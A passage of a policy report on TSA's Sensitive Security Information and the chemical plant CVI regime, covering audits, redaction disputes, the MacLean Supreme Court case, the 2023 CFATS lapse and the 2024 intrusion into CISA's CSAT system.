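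Everyone with a duty to protect SSI is a "covered person", including airlines, airport operators, pipeline companies and government employees. The duty also passes to those who receive the information. TSA's public guide to the rules, *Sensitive Security Information*, explains that an airline may give SSI to a vendor that needs it for its work, and that the vendor, its employees and its contractors then become covered persons too. Covered persons must mark SSI, share it only with other covered persons who need to know it, and dispose of it properly. They must also send outside requests for SSI to TSA. For example, an airport that receives a request under a state open-records law may not release a document that might contain SSI until TSA has reviewed and redacted it.

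These duties apply to documents companies write themselves. An airline's security program can be SSI even though the airline wrote it and keeps it on its own computers, whereas CUI would generally cover only the copy the airline gave to the government.

The physical precautions are modest. Covered persons may use any type of lock and any computer system that restricts access to authorized people, and TSA recommends passwords but does not require them. As with other CUI, access to SSI does not require a security clearance, so TSA can share it with baggage screeners and airline staff.

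The rules are less clear about a person who gets SSI through a leak. Part 1520 covers people who receive access in the ways it allows, so a stranger who finds a document online seems to fall outside it. TSA has sometimes taken a broader view. *TSA Found to be Abusing Pseudo-Classification System (Again)*, by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, includes a journalist among the people TSA threatened for sharing SSI.

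Members of Congress have stronger grounds for disclosing SSI. In July 2011 Representative Jason Chaffetz disclosed parts of a presentation on airport security breaches that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had given him. A department lawyer accused him of unlawfully releasing SSI. Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the oversight committee, answered that the rules do not cover Congress. The text of Part 1520 supports his reading, because its definition of a covered person does not mention members of Congress or their staff. The statute also forbids TSA to use its SSI power to withhold information from a congressional committee authorized to have it.

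### Requests, lawsuits and penalties

The statute authorizes the SSI regulations "notwithstanding section 552 of title 5", which is FOIA, so TSA cites Exemption 3 when it withholds SSI from a requester. A federal appeals court upheld the FAA's earlier version of this power in 1993, after a consumer group asked to see security rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the judges treated the danger of disclosure as a prediction about the future as well as a finding of fact. Judges are usually reluctant to overrule a security agency's predictions, so a requester who thinks TSA has exaggerated a danger will probably find it hard to win.

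A TSA official told GAO that the agency processed 99 requests involving SSI in 2003 and 129 in 2004. It granted 63 of the 2003 requests and 92 of the 2004 requests in part, and denied the rest entirely. One would expect many redactions when requests involve SSI, but TSA granted none of these in full.

SSI protection originally had no time limit. GAO found that a document could remain SSI forever unless somebody outside TSA asked for it. TSA could declare in writing that information no longer qualified, but had never done so. Congress added a time limit through an appropriations law in 2006. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, TSA must now release SSI more than three years old on request, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that it must stay protected. The limit still depends on somebody making a request, so a document that nobody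 knows about can stay restricted indefinitely.

SSI also causes difficulties in court. In 2003 federal prosecutors in Miami charged a former baggage screener with stealing from passengers' luggage. The judge ruled that the defense could cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses, which might have revealed TSA's training and security procedures. The prosecutors and TSA dropped the case. People TSA itself accused of breaking security rules already had a limited right to see SSI, but only to prepare their response.

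The 2006 law created a similar route for civil lawsuits in federal district courts. A party must show that it has a substantial need for the SSI and cannot get equivalent information elsewhere without undue hardship. The party or its lawyer can then become a covered person for that case, under a judge's protective order and after a criminal history check and a terrorism assessment. The Secretary can still block access by showing that it would present a risk of harm to the nation. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the lawyer can use the document without making it public.

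TSA can impose a civil fine on a covered person who wrongfully discloses SSI, or order corrective action, and a federal employee can lose their job, but nobody can go to prison merely for disclosing SSI. Much like the CUI rules, Title 49 forbids officials from using the label to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. TSA has to apply this prohibition, often to its own conduct.

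### The 2005 audit

Two members of the House Appropriations Committee asked for an audit after TSA marked some of its written answers to Congress as SSI, although it had not treated the same information as sensitive a month earlier. GAO carried out the audit between January and April 2005.

GAO found that TSA had no written guidance, beyond the regulation itself, for deciding what was SSI. Any employee could apply the label. TSA could not tell GAO how many employees did so or how many documents they had marked, and it had no procedure for monitoring their decisions. Some staff, such as those who handled FOIA requests, had received a briefing on the regulations, but TSA did not offer specialized training to everyone who made these decisions.

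In October 2004, TSA's own Internal Security Policy Board wrote that the identification of SSI often appeared "ad-hoc, marked by confusion and disagreement". The board thought that unsure employees could restrict information needlessly or release something dangerous.

GAO recommended clear guidance, clear responsibility for designations, internal monitoring and specialized training. DHS generally agreed with the recommendations but objected to much of GAO's analysis. It thought GAO had judged SSI by the standards of classified information. It argued that limiting the number of employees who could designate SSI would create bottlenecks, and that a wrong mark on an internal document did not harm the public because the FOIA office would review the document afresh if anyone requested it. GAO replied that people may not know a document exists, and that the time and expense of a FOIA request could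 discourage those who do.

I think GAO had the stronger argument, although DHS's point about bottlenecks has some merit. TSA has tens of thousands of employees, and sending every document to a small central office would slow down urgent warnings. But GAO wanted named officials to be responsible for the decisions made by employees in their part of the agency, and had not proposed central review of every document.

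TSA had already set up an SSI office in February 2005 and told GAO it was preparing guidance with examples for each category. The next investigation focused largely on whether senior officials listened to that office.

### What the House investigators found

The House oversight committee's investigation grew out of the 2011 argument over Chaffetz's presentation. Andrew Colsky, a former director of the SSI office, told the committee he was worried about how the department managed the program. The staff then interviewed current and former employees and collected internal emails. Issa, a Republican, and Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, published the results in 2014.

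The committee concluded that TSA had improperly labeled some information as SSI to avoid releasing it. In the best-documented example, several news organizations requested a video in 2009 of Chaffetz passing through an airport checkpoint. The SSI office reviewed it and found no SSI. Lee Kair, the assistant administrator for security operations, disagreed, and TSA's chief counsel asked how quickly the agency could "mask the pat-down". Colsky wrote in an email that neither the regulation nor his office's guidance gave him any reason to consider the blurred part SSI. TSA released the video with the pat-down obscured.

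Colsky also testified that senior officials had put "extreme pressure" on staff to mark embarrassing information about body scanners as SSI. He said that he had heard some of this from other people and overheard the rest, so it is weaker evidence than the emails about the video, which were written at the time and show officials overruling the office.

The committee found that TSA had also made the opposite mistake, releasing information it should have protected. Its public affairs staff repeatedly told the press that air marshals had been aboard particular flights, although the SSI office tried to protect that information. In May 2008 the staff posted body scanner images on TSA's website, though Colsky said that a meeting had already designated them as SSI. When a TSA lawyer asked about the posting, the SSI office's deputy director, Robert Metzler, answered that the images would probably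 stay up, and the lawyer remarked that it was too late to protect them. Yet when a privacy group requested uncensored scanner images the following year, DHS withheld 2,000 of them and 376 pages of training materials.

TSA's leaders had reasons for some of these releases. Metzler said they had wanted to respond to public concern about the scanners. Kip Hawley, TSA's administrator at the time, defended one release about air marshals by saying that disclosure had "real and timely security benefits". The regulation gives the administrator the final decision, and Metzler did not dispute that, but he complained that the leaders often failed to write their decisions down. If TSA had published one scanner image, his staff had to guess whether they should still protect a similar image in a training manual or a conference presentation.

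The SSI office's position within TSA also gave it little leverage. TSA had moved the office several times and eventually put it under the Federal Air Marshal Service, where Colsky thought it no longer had access to decision-makers. He called the SSI office a "throwaway office". TSA replied that the move made sense because the air marshals' chief security officer already managed classified information.

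TSA set out procedures for SSI guidance and training in a 2008 directive, and in April 2012 it brought many separate policies together in a new handbook. It also introduced online training for all employees, including the public affairs staff, and a system for any employee to report a breach. The committee called these significant improvements but thought they did little to stop political appointees from bypassing the process. It recommended that the administrator explain in writing, before any release, the reasons for overriding the SSI office.

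### Redactions in the Inspector General's reports

Two years later John Roth, the DHS Inspector General, made a similar complaint. In September 2016 his office, which investigates the department independently of its managers, sent TSA a draft summary of ten reports it had published on the security of computer systems at nine airports. TSA's SSI office returned the draft with redactions. Roth objected in a memo attached to DHS OIG's *Summary Report on Audits of Security Controls for TSA Information Technology Systems* (2016). He showed that TSA had already let much of the same information become public, or was leaving comparable information visible elsewhere in the document.

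| What TSA redacted | What was already public or left visible |
|---|---|
| Battery warnings, temperature and humidity in server rooms at Dallas/Fort Worth | The same details in a 2014 audit |
| Fire protection in server rooms at Kennedy | The same details in a January 2015 audit |
| The average number of serious software weaknesses on servers at San Francisco | Figures for the individual servers in a May 2015 audit |
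| A statement that TSA was not scanning certain servers at three airports | The same statement about three other airports on the same page |
| The number of server-room deficiencies at four airports | Similar information about five other airports on the same pages |
| Whether three airports had technical security problems | Comparable information about the other airports in the same table |

The FAA had argued in 1997 that facts that are harmless in separate reports may help an attacker when combined. That argument could be used to defend the first three redactions, but the original reports were still public, and it does not explain why TSA protected information about some airports but not others in the same table. Roth concluded that TSA was "abusing its stewardship of the SSI program" and that none of the redactions would make anyone safer.

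TSA agreed with the audit's two recommendations on computer security. Roth published the report with the redactions to meet his deadline, but appealed to TSA's administrator to remove them. He had good reason to doubt that the appeal would succeed. According to POGO, he had written twice to the agency's head about redactions in an earlier report. After almost two months, he got a reply from the head of the SSI office, the office whose decision he was challenging, who upheld the redactions.

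The Inspector General's office then examined the whole SSI program at the request of House committee leaders. DHS OIG (2018) looked at 80 of the SSI office's reviews and found that staff followed their procedures but still made errors in marking text for redaction. Some of the guides that help employees recognize SSI were out of date. The SSI office settled most complaints about redactions informally and did not track them consistently, so their total number was unknown. HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, reported that the error rate was 10%, that some guides had not been updated for up to a decade, and that the Inspector General's office had found no unreasonable redactions.

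That last finding counts in TSA's favor, though it is hard to reconcile with Roth's memo of little more than a year before. It also has little bearing on the House committee's main complaint, which was about senior officials who ignored the SSI office, because the Inspector General's staff sampled the work of the office itself. The review recommended that TSA update the guides regularly, track challenges, and record its reasons when it changed a redaction decision.

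### The screening manual

TSA put one of its most sensitive manuals on the internet during a period when it was withholding some other documents too readily. DHS OIG's *TSA's Breach of Sensitive Security Information* (2010) reconstructs how this happened.

The manual set out TSA's procedures for managing passenger and baggage screening. Some airports use private screening companies, and bidders for this work needed to know the procedures. TSA at first showed them the full manual on a password-protected site after they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Its privacy staff and lawyers then objected that the agency had not done the assessment required before collecting the personal information in those agreements. TSA stopped using the agreements, and it gave bidders for a contract at Key West no manual. One bidder complained that its rivals still had copies from earlier competitions. TSA decided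 to give everyone a redacted version next time.

On July 7, 2008, staff of the SSI office met at 1 p.m. to agree on the redactions and finished the files by 2:47 p.m. They had covered the sensitive passages with black boxes but left the text in the file, so anyone who moved a box could read it. This mistake was easy to make because the office's written instructions called for two redacted versions with the same name, only one of which was secure. A simple text search would have revealed the problem, but nobody did one properly, and no second person checked the file.

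TSA posted the manual on a federal contracting website on March 3, 2009, as part of a competition to run screening at seven airports in Montana. A week later someone noticed that the pages still carried the SSI header and footer. The SSI office told the contracting staff that no harm had been done and sent a new file with the header and footer blacked out. It did not check the redaction boxes covering the sensitive text. TSA posted this second file on March 16.

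Both versions stayed online for about nine months, even after TSA had awarded the contract. On December 5 a TSA employee reported the problem to the SSI office and several others. The agency's senior leaders did not hear about it until 8:40 the next evening, after a separate email to the people who ran TSA's blog. Less than two hours later, TSA asked for the files to be removed.

The Inspector General made five recommendations, including that someone other than the redactor check that nobody could recover the hidden text. TSA and the DHS privacy office accepted them all. TSA also made one employee responsible for quality checks and ordered staff to treat all screening procedures as SSI in their entirety until further review. The order was understandable as an emergency measure, but it shows how a careless release can lead to more secrecy.

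The breach began when TSA replaced controlled sharing with a public document in which the sensitive information was protected only if a technical step worked perfectly. It had little to do with how strict the SSI rules were. Part 1520 allowed TSA to share the manual with companies that needed it if they protected it, and TSA had done so without any known leak.

### Robert MacLean

The most important legal test of SSI began with a text message and reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), the main source for this account. Robert MacLean became a federal air marshal in 2001 and was stationed in Las Vegas.

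In late July 2003 DHS warned that al Qaeda was planning to hijack passenger flights, possibly before the end of the summer. TSA briefed every air marshal in person. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. The message was unclassified, had no SSI marking, and went to an unsecured phone.

MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required air marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long nonstop ones. He asked a supervisor, who told him that TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the Inspector General's office, where an agent told him that nothing could be done, so he told a reporter at MSNBC about the cancellations. After the story appeared, members of Congress protested, and TSA reversed the decision within 24 hours.

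TSA did not know who had talked to the reporter until MacLean appeared in disguise on NBC in September 2004 to criticize the air marshals' dress code. Colleagues recognized his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted disclosing the text message. In April 2006, TSA fired him for disclosing SSI without authorization.

The agency designated the message as SSI about three years after sending it. POGO, which supported MacLean in court, dates the designation to four months after TSA fired him, but the House committee's account places it before the firing. The sequence may not have mattered much legally, because the regulations in force in 2003 already covered details of air marshals' deployments and missions. By the time he reached the Supreme Court, MacLean no longer disputed that the regulations prohibited what he had done. In practice, though, TSA had punished him for failing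 to recognize that an unmarked message was SSI.

He argued that the federal whistleblower law protected him. It forbids agencies to punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It makes two exceptions, one for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and one for information that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret in the interest of national defense or foreign affairs. SSI is not classified, so the government relied on the first.

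The board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled against MacLean in 2011. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 2013, and in January 2015 the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision, seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion.

The first question was whether a prohibition in TSA's regulations counted as a prohibition "by law". Roberts held that it did not, mainly because of the wording. The whistleblower statute uses the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times, once in the same sentence as the exception, but the exception itself mentions only "law". Congress had presumably left out the other words on purpose. Roberts also noted that the exception for executive orders requires the president to act personally, so it would be odd if any agency could create an exception by issuing a regulation. An agency that disliked whistleblowers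 could then write a rule against whistleblowing, even though Congress had passed the statute because it did not trust agencies to police themselves.

The government suggested that "law" might at least include regulations with the force of law, as the Court had held in an earlier case about a different statute. Roberts answered that the contrast in wording showed Congress meant something narrower here. The government also proposed counting only regulations that Congress had expressly ordered an agency to make, but could not find an example of anyone using "law" in that sense.

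Roberts held that section 114(r) itself prohibited nothing. The statute required TSA to make regulations and gave it considerable discretion over what to forbid, so the ban on MacLean's disclosure came from TSA, not Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented on this second point. According to Oyez, a Supreme Court archive, she argued that the Homeland Security Act did explicitly prohibit such disclosures. Her reading has some merit, because Congress wrote that TSA "shall" prohibit the disclosure of information that would harm transport security, which looks more like a requirement than a grant of discretion. But an employee could not tell from the statute alone that a message about hotel costs and canceled missions was forbidden, and would have to check the regulations.

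The government had warned that the ruling would endanger the public by letting each of TSA's 60,000 employees decide whether to keep SSI secret. Roberts accepted that the concern was legitimate but said that Congress or the president would have to address it. Congress could prohibit particular disclosures by statute, and the president could issue an executive order if the secrecy served national defense or foreign affairs.

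The decision was narrow and left the SSI regulations and the FOIA exemption in force. TSA can still fine an airline that leaks its security program and dismiss an employee who reveals SSI carelessly or for money. The whistleblower law in the case covers federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so it would not have protected an airline worker who did what MacLean did. The appeals court had also left open whether MacLean's own disclosure met the law's other requirements.

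Still, the case shows that although Section 114(r) allows TSA to refuse a public request for a document, it does not by itself allow TSA to punish an employee who gives the same document to a reporter because he reasonably believes that it reveals a serious danger.

### When the agency decides what others may see

TSA's administrator has the final say over what counts as SSI and must also answer for the failures that SSI documents describe. This has probably affected at least some decisions, but it is harder to tell how much of the record it explains.

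Some of TSA's inconsistent handling of SSI looks like ordinary disorganization. In 2005 employees had almost no guidance, and in 2018 some of their guides were ten years old, so they would often have disagreed about whether a given sentence was SSI. The release of the manual was a technical blunder from which TSA had nothing to gain. But confusion does not easily explain the handling of the pat-down video, where the specialists gave a clear answer and their superiors overruled them. TSA was not consistently cautious either. It publicized air marshals and scanner images when its leaders thought publicity would help, against the advice of the staff responsible for protecting that information.

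Outsiders, such as ordinary FOIA requesters, can rarely tell a careless redaction from a self-serving one, because they can't see the missing text. Roth could make a detailed case only because his own office had written the report and had already published much of the same information.

In 2004, the Congressional Research Service suggested an outside board that could accept or reject TSA's reasons for withholding information. It noted that such a board might be slow, and that critics might not trust it if most of its members were former transport officials. Ten years later, the House committee found that the administrator still made the final decision.

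The Inspector General's 2018 review appears to be the last public audit of the SSI program itself. A more recent dispute concerned classification rather than SSI. Investigators from the same office had tested airport checkpoints by trying to smuggle simulated weapons and explosives through them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that DHS had designated a key finding Top Secret and limited it to thirteen people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Then-Secretary Kristi Noem had told Congress that all the report's recommendations were in place. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, and that since September 2025 it had been unable to discuss the matter properly with TSA, which would have to fix the problem.

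## Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information: chemical plants

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) has the strictest rules of the four regimes. Before reading a chemical plant's security plan, a person normally had to take a training course, get a personal authorization number and have a specific task that required the document. The rules also bound anyone who knowingly received a leaked copy, whereas the CUI and SSI rules don't clearly do so. But Congress let the underlying law expire in July 2023, and six months later intruders compromised the government's online system for filing the plans.

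### What plants had to file

CVI protects documents produced under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a program meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing chemicals to make weapons. Congress ordered the program in the homeland security budget law for 2007. CISA's *Defining Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* explains that the same law required DHS to protect the information it collected. DHS started the program in 2007, and CISA later ran it.

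Any facility that held more than a set amount of any of over 300 "chemicals of interest" first had to complete a survey, called a Top-Screen, about the chemicals, their storage and the layout of the site. DHS used the answers to identify high-risk facilities and sort them into four tiers. By February 2018 it had assessed 29,195 facilities with its latest method and judged 3,500 of them high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018).

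High-risk plants then had to file two more documents, which CISA (2024) described in a letter to the industry. In a security vulnerability assessment, the plant identified its critical assets and analyzed its weaknesses, such as poor training or too little money. In a site security plan, it listed the measures it had taken or planned to meet eighteen performance standards, which ranged from fences to computer security. Plants also had to check workers and unescorted visitors for terrorist ties, and many did this by sending names and dates of birth to the government.

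Plants submitted their information through a website called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). Inspectors visited high-risk plants about every two years to check the site against its security plan. A plant that ignored an order to fix a problem risked a fine or a shutdown.

The vulnerability assessment has much in common with a red-team report. The organization that knew the hazard best had to describe the weaknesses in writing and send that description to the government, and the document would have been useful to an attacker.

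### How the rules worked

Section 623 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2023) gives CVI its legal protection. The handling rules are in *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), section 27.400 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lists nine kinds of CVI, including vulnerability assessments, security plans, inspection documents and DHS's letters about them. Most of these became CVI as soon as they were created, without an official having to designate them.

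Someone who heard CVI in an unmarked form, such as a phone call, also had to make a reasonable effort to write it down, mark the note and tell the speaker that the information needed protection. The purpose was presumably to record what people had passed on, but the rule also meant that a conversation could create a new sensitive document.

All nine kinds concern the security of chemical facilities. The last is a catch-all that DHS could use for similar information, but only if someone had developed it "for chemical facility security purposes". CVI would therefore not cover an AI model's advice on making a chemical weapon, or anything about biology.

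The rules bound everyone with a need to know, and anyone else who gained access to information that they knew, or should reasonably have known, was CVI. A journalist who received a marked security plan from an unhappy employee would therefore have had to lock it up, show it only to people with a need to know, and report the leak. A court might not have enforced all of those duties against a journalist, but Part 1520, the SSI regulation, imposes no such duties on a journalist in that position.

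#### Training and numbered users

CISA's *Disclosure of Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* limits access to people who need to know the information and are CVI Authorized Users, meaning they have completed the agency's training, applied and received a unique number. Before sharing a document, the holder was supposed to ask the recipient for this number and could call a help desk to confirm it. CISA allowed an exception for emergencies.

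Section 27.400 does not mention these numbers, but it lets the department make access depend on a background check or other safeguards it finds satisfactory, and the user system seems to be based on that power. The department could also require a nondisclosure agreement, or decide that only named people or classes of people needed to see a particular document.

Applying was fairly easy. CISA estimated that the application took half an hour, and it did not require a security clearance, so a chemist at a university could have qualified if DHS or a plant needed their advice on the program. The Federal Register's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) lists 11,444 applications in 2020, 12,931 in 2021 and 14,252 in 2022. The main advantage over CUI was that the government had a list of everyone who had promised to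 follow the rules.

The government had no list of who had seen which document. Companies could pass CVI to their own staff, lawyers and consultants without telling the government, if those people were authorized users with a need to know. CISA's *Disclosing CVI within a Facility and Among Private Sector Entities* encourages companies to keep a log of such disclosures but does not require one.

The rules for storing CVI were stricter than those for SSI, which can be kept under any kind of lock. Holders who did not have CVI in their physical possession had to keep it in a secure container, such as a safe, that only people with a need to know could open. Private holders had to destroy CVI completely once they no longer needed it for security work. Section 27.400 sets no date on which information stops being CVI, whereas SSI becomes easier to obtain after three years.

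#### Requests, courts and penalties

Section 623 goes further than most laws that agencies cite under Exemption 3. It exempts the protected information from FOIA entirely. Once the information is shared with state or local officials, nobody may disclose it under a state or local law, so a county fire department that held a plant's security plan could not release it under the state's open-records act. If a document mixed CVI with other material, DHS could release the rest. The section also leaves DHS free to give CVI to a member of Congress who asks for it.

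In proceedings to enforce the program, CVI had to be treated "as if the information were classified information". If DHS took a plant's owner to court over a security failure, the government could ask the judge privately for permission to black out the CVI, replace it with a summary, or admit the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge had to agree if the substitute gave the owner enough to prepare a defense, and the government could appeal a refusal immediately. In lawsuits unrelated to enforcement, nobody could have CVI unless the Secretary of Homeland Security chose to allow it. A worker suing over an injury would have had no equivalent of the route that Congress created in 2006 for civil litigants who need SSI.

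A person who broke the CVI rules could face a civil fine, an order to retrieve the document or stop disclosing it, and the loss of authorized user status. Federal employees could also face discipline. Section 27.400 contains no criminal penalty, so somebody who leaked a plant's vulnerability assessment would have risked much less than somebody who leaked a classified one.

The government might have had a somewhat better case against a whistleblower who disclosed CVI than it had against Robert MacLean, the air marshal. The statute behind SSI left TSA to decide what to keep secret, while section 623 specifically requires protection of vulnerability assessments and site security plans. But the ban on disclosures by individuals is mostly in the regulation for CVI, as it is for SSI, so a court that followed the Supreme Court's reasoning in MacLean's case could easily have ruled for the whistleblower.

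### What local emergency planners could not see

In April 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded during a fire at a storage site in West, Texas, killing fifteen people, including twelve first responders. President Obama then ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety. Among other things, the agencies committed to share some CFATS data with local officials, while limiting the most sensitive parts to people with a need to know.

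Five years later GAO examined whether the data had arrived. Local emergency planning committees, which bring together firefighters, hospitals, officials and plant operators, mostly relied on inventory forms that plants file under a 1986 community right-to-know law. GAO compared the two lists of chemicals and found that, depending on state rules, the forms might leave out more than 200 of the chemicals that CFATS covered. From a random sample, it estimated that 32% of the high-risk plants, plus or minus five percentage points, had at least one such chemical. Some of these chemicals need special treatment in a fire. Aluminum powder, for example, gives off flammable gas when it touches water, so crews have to use sand or a dry chemical instead.

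The missing details were available in an online portal called the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, where approved users could see a plant's name, location, risk tier and chemicals. GAO interviewed officials from fifteen committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk plants:

- Thirteen committees had no access to CFATS data in the portal, and eleven of those said access would be helpful or critical.
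- Eleven did not know which plants in their area CFATS regulated.
- Seven had never heard of the portal.

GAO did not choose the fifteen committees at random from the more than 3,000 that exist, so these figures cannot be generalized to the whole country. A more informative figure comes from DHS, which reported that only fourteen accounts belonging to city or county staff could see the names and quantities of chemicals at CFATS plants.

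It is harder to say how much of this the CVI rules caused. The law required DHS to provide the information needed to prepare first responders, but let it decide what was appropriate and did not require it to give the data to responders directly. Patrick Coyle's blog, Chemical Facility Security News (2018), commented that getting CVI access was "not terribly difficult" but that local officials had to find out about it and apply. *Accessing Chemical Facility Information*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), describes two levels of access. The lower level showed the name and location of any plant that had filed a Top-Screen, and the higher one added CVI such as the plant's risk tier. So even an official who had not met the full CVI requirements could learn which local plants had reported chemicals.

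Most of the failure therefore seems to be due to poor publicity. But restricted systems are prone to that problem, because people seldom apply to see information they do not know exists. Coyle also argued that much of the protected data in the portal probably should not have been CVI, because the 1986 law already entitled the committees to it. If that is right, DHS was requiring firefighters to take a training course before they could see information they could have demanded from the plant.

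DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to promote the portal and promised to contact the committees responsible for the top quarter of high-risk plants by early 2019. GAO replied that the effort should cover all high-risk plants, and later closed the recommendation as implemented. By September 2020, program staff had engaged with committees or their representatives in 937 counties, which contained about 70% of the high-risk plants. The portal had also gained nearly 1,000 new state-level users in fiscal year 2019 alone. The published update, however, gives no new figure for local accounts, which had been the weakest point.

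### The lapse of July 2023

Congress never made CFATS permanent. It renewed the program for four years in 2014 and extended it afterwards, but the last extension ran out on July 27, 2023, leaving the program without legal authority.

The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS for two years, but Axios (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that Paul said the program burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies, citing GAO for the last point. GAO had found in 2021 that six of eight other federal chemical programs had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS, but it had also found gaps, because the law exempted certain facilities from CFATS.

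As soon as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired, about 3,300 high-risk plants no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to a CISA notice quoted in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CISA also stopped inspecting the plants and closed the portal through which they had submitted names to be screened for terrorist ties. It encouraged them to keep up their security and offered a voluntary advice program called ChemLock.

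#### CISA's position on the old data

The fate of CVI is less clear, because the lapse removed the legal authority for keeping the information secret as well as for requiring filings. The regulation still appeared in the eCFR in August 2026, but CISA had stated in the Federal Register in September 2024 that the text, including its rules on protecting information, was "inactive due to the lapse in authority".

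CISA said it still held the information that plants had submitted before the lapse, still received requests for it, and still handled it under the old CVI procedures. Only authorized users with a need to know could get access, and CISA would train people who were not yet authorized. The application website was gone, so people applied by emailing a form. CISA expected about 150 applications a year unless Congress revived the program, compared with its usual estimate of 20,000.

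CISA turned from section 623 to a more general authority, section 652(e)(1)(J), which requires the agency to protect material it receives from unauthorized disclosure and to ensure that people use it only for official duties. That is a sensible basis for telling CISA's own staff to secure the files. But the provision, as CISA quotes it, does not mention FOIA, state records laws, courts or fines, all of which section 623 or the CVI regulation covered explicitly.

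A requester could argue that the special bar on FOIA requests expired with the program. The U.S. Code's note on section 623 supports that argument because it records that the authority under the section ended on July 27, 2023. CISA could answer that the section still protects information collected while it was in force, or that section 652 is itself an Exemption 3 statute. The second answer looks weak because section 652's phrase "any material received" is probably too broad to meet Exemption 3's tests. Some of the files would probably be exempt as confidential business information anyway.

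The copies that companies keep seem to have even less protection. Section 652 applies to information that CISA receives, and CISA accepts that it cannot enforce the CFATS regulation. If a former employee now published a plant's 2022 vulnerability assessment, the company might sue for breach of contract, but it is hard to see how the government could impose a CVI fine.

#### Outside analysis and new information

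Coyle (2025), in *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, pointed out that CISA had never applied CVI to ChemLock. The agency reasoned that ChemLock was a separate program and that no statute extended CVI protection to it. Coyle concluded that any law replacing CFATS with ChemLock would have to specifically protect the information plants submitted, and that adapting CVI was the obvious way to do so.

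A plant that discovers a serious weakness today has no duty to report it, and if it asks CISA for help through ChemLock, its description of the problem will not be CVI. Old assessments are therefore better protected than new ones, at least inside CISA, although the new ones are more likely to be accurate.

The voluntary program has shrunk. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes a summary of the fiscal year 2026 budget that cut chemical inspectors and headquarters staff and eliminated ChemLock. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) still described ChemLock as a current program, but CISA officials said they had limited several of its services in 2025 because they lacked resources. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

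Congress had still not restored CFATS when GAO published its report in September 2026. CISA said in 2024 that the administration wanted the program back, and industry groups have lobbied for its return. Representative Laurel Lee tried to revive it through an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation. CISA had rejected GAO's recommendation to find a voluntary way of checking plant workers for terrorist ties, although CISA's own officials called the lack of such checks a significant risk.

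### The 2024 intrusion

After the lapse, CISA still had sixteen years of filings in CSAT. In January 2024, intruders exploited flaws in the Ivanti remote-access device that connected the system to outside networks. The dates below come mainly from CISA's letters and from government documents that Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, attached to a letter of complaint.

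| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 19 | CISA orders federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti products. |
| January 23 | The intrusion begins, according to CISA's later letters. DHS's first analysis found signs of it from about January 25. |
| January 25–26 | A security researcher and a vendor warn CISA, which takes CSAT offline on January 26. |
| March 8 | The press reports that CISA has taken two systems offline. |
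| March 25 | DHS decides that the intrusion is a "major incident" under federal law. |
| March 29 | DHS notifies committees of Congress. |
| April 21 | DHS sends Congress a fuller account. |
| June 20 | CISA writes to the plants and to the people whose data were at risk. |

Easterly, CISA's director at the time, told Grassley that the agency had "rapidly complied" with its own order of January 19. If so, the order came too late or did too little to keep out the intruders, who arrived within a week. They installed a tool that let them send commands to the device and used it several times over two days.

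The data at risk included Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments and security plans. CSAT also held personal details of 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for terrorist screening. Every record had a full name and date of birth, fewer than half included citizenship, and under 1% contained items such as passport numbers. The system also held the names, job titles and business contact details of CVI Authorized Users. CISA (2024) told those users that an intruder might have seen their accounts. This would have given the intruder a list of people who could open the documents.

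#### What CISA could establish

CISA told plants in June that it had finished its investigation and found no data theft and no sign that the intruders had moved beyond the Ivanti device. The information in CSAT was encrypted, and the intruders could not see the keys with the kind of access they had.

DHS had been less reassuring in its April account to Congress. It too reported no evidence of theft, but it said that CISA had "limited visibility" inside the "antiquated" system and could not rule out access or theft with a high degree of confidence. It also disclosed that CISA had found copies of the encryption keys stored within the CSAT environment, although the system's design should have hidden them from the intruders. The June letters warned that someone could have accessed the information improperly, but they left out both details.

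The investigation was still under way in April, so CISA may have become more confident by June, but the letters do not explain how. More time will not necessarily produce the missing evidence if a system keeps poor records of its activity. The public documents show at most that theft looks unlikely but cannot be ruled out. Grassley complained in March 2025 that CISA had still not sent him its forensic findings or answered several of his questions.

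DHS rated the risk to the people in the screening records as moderate. By April it had not identified the intruders, but it noted that their methods matched those described in earlier warnings about hackers working for foreign governments.

#### When people were told

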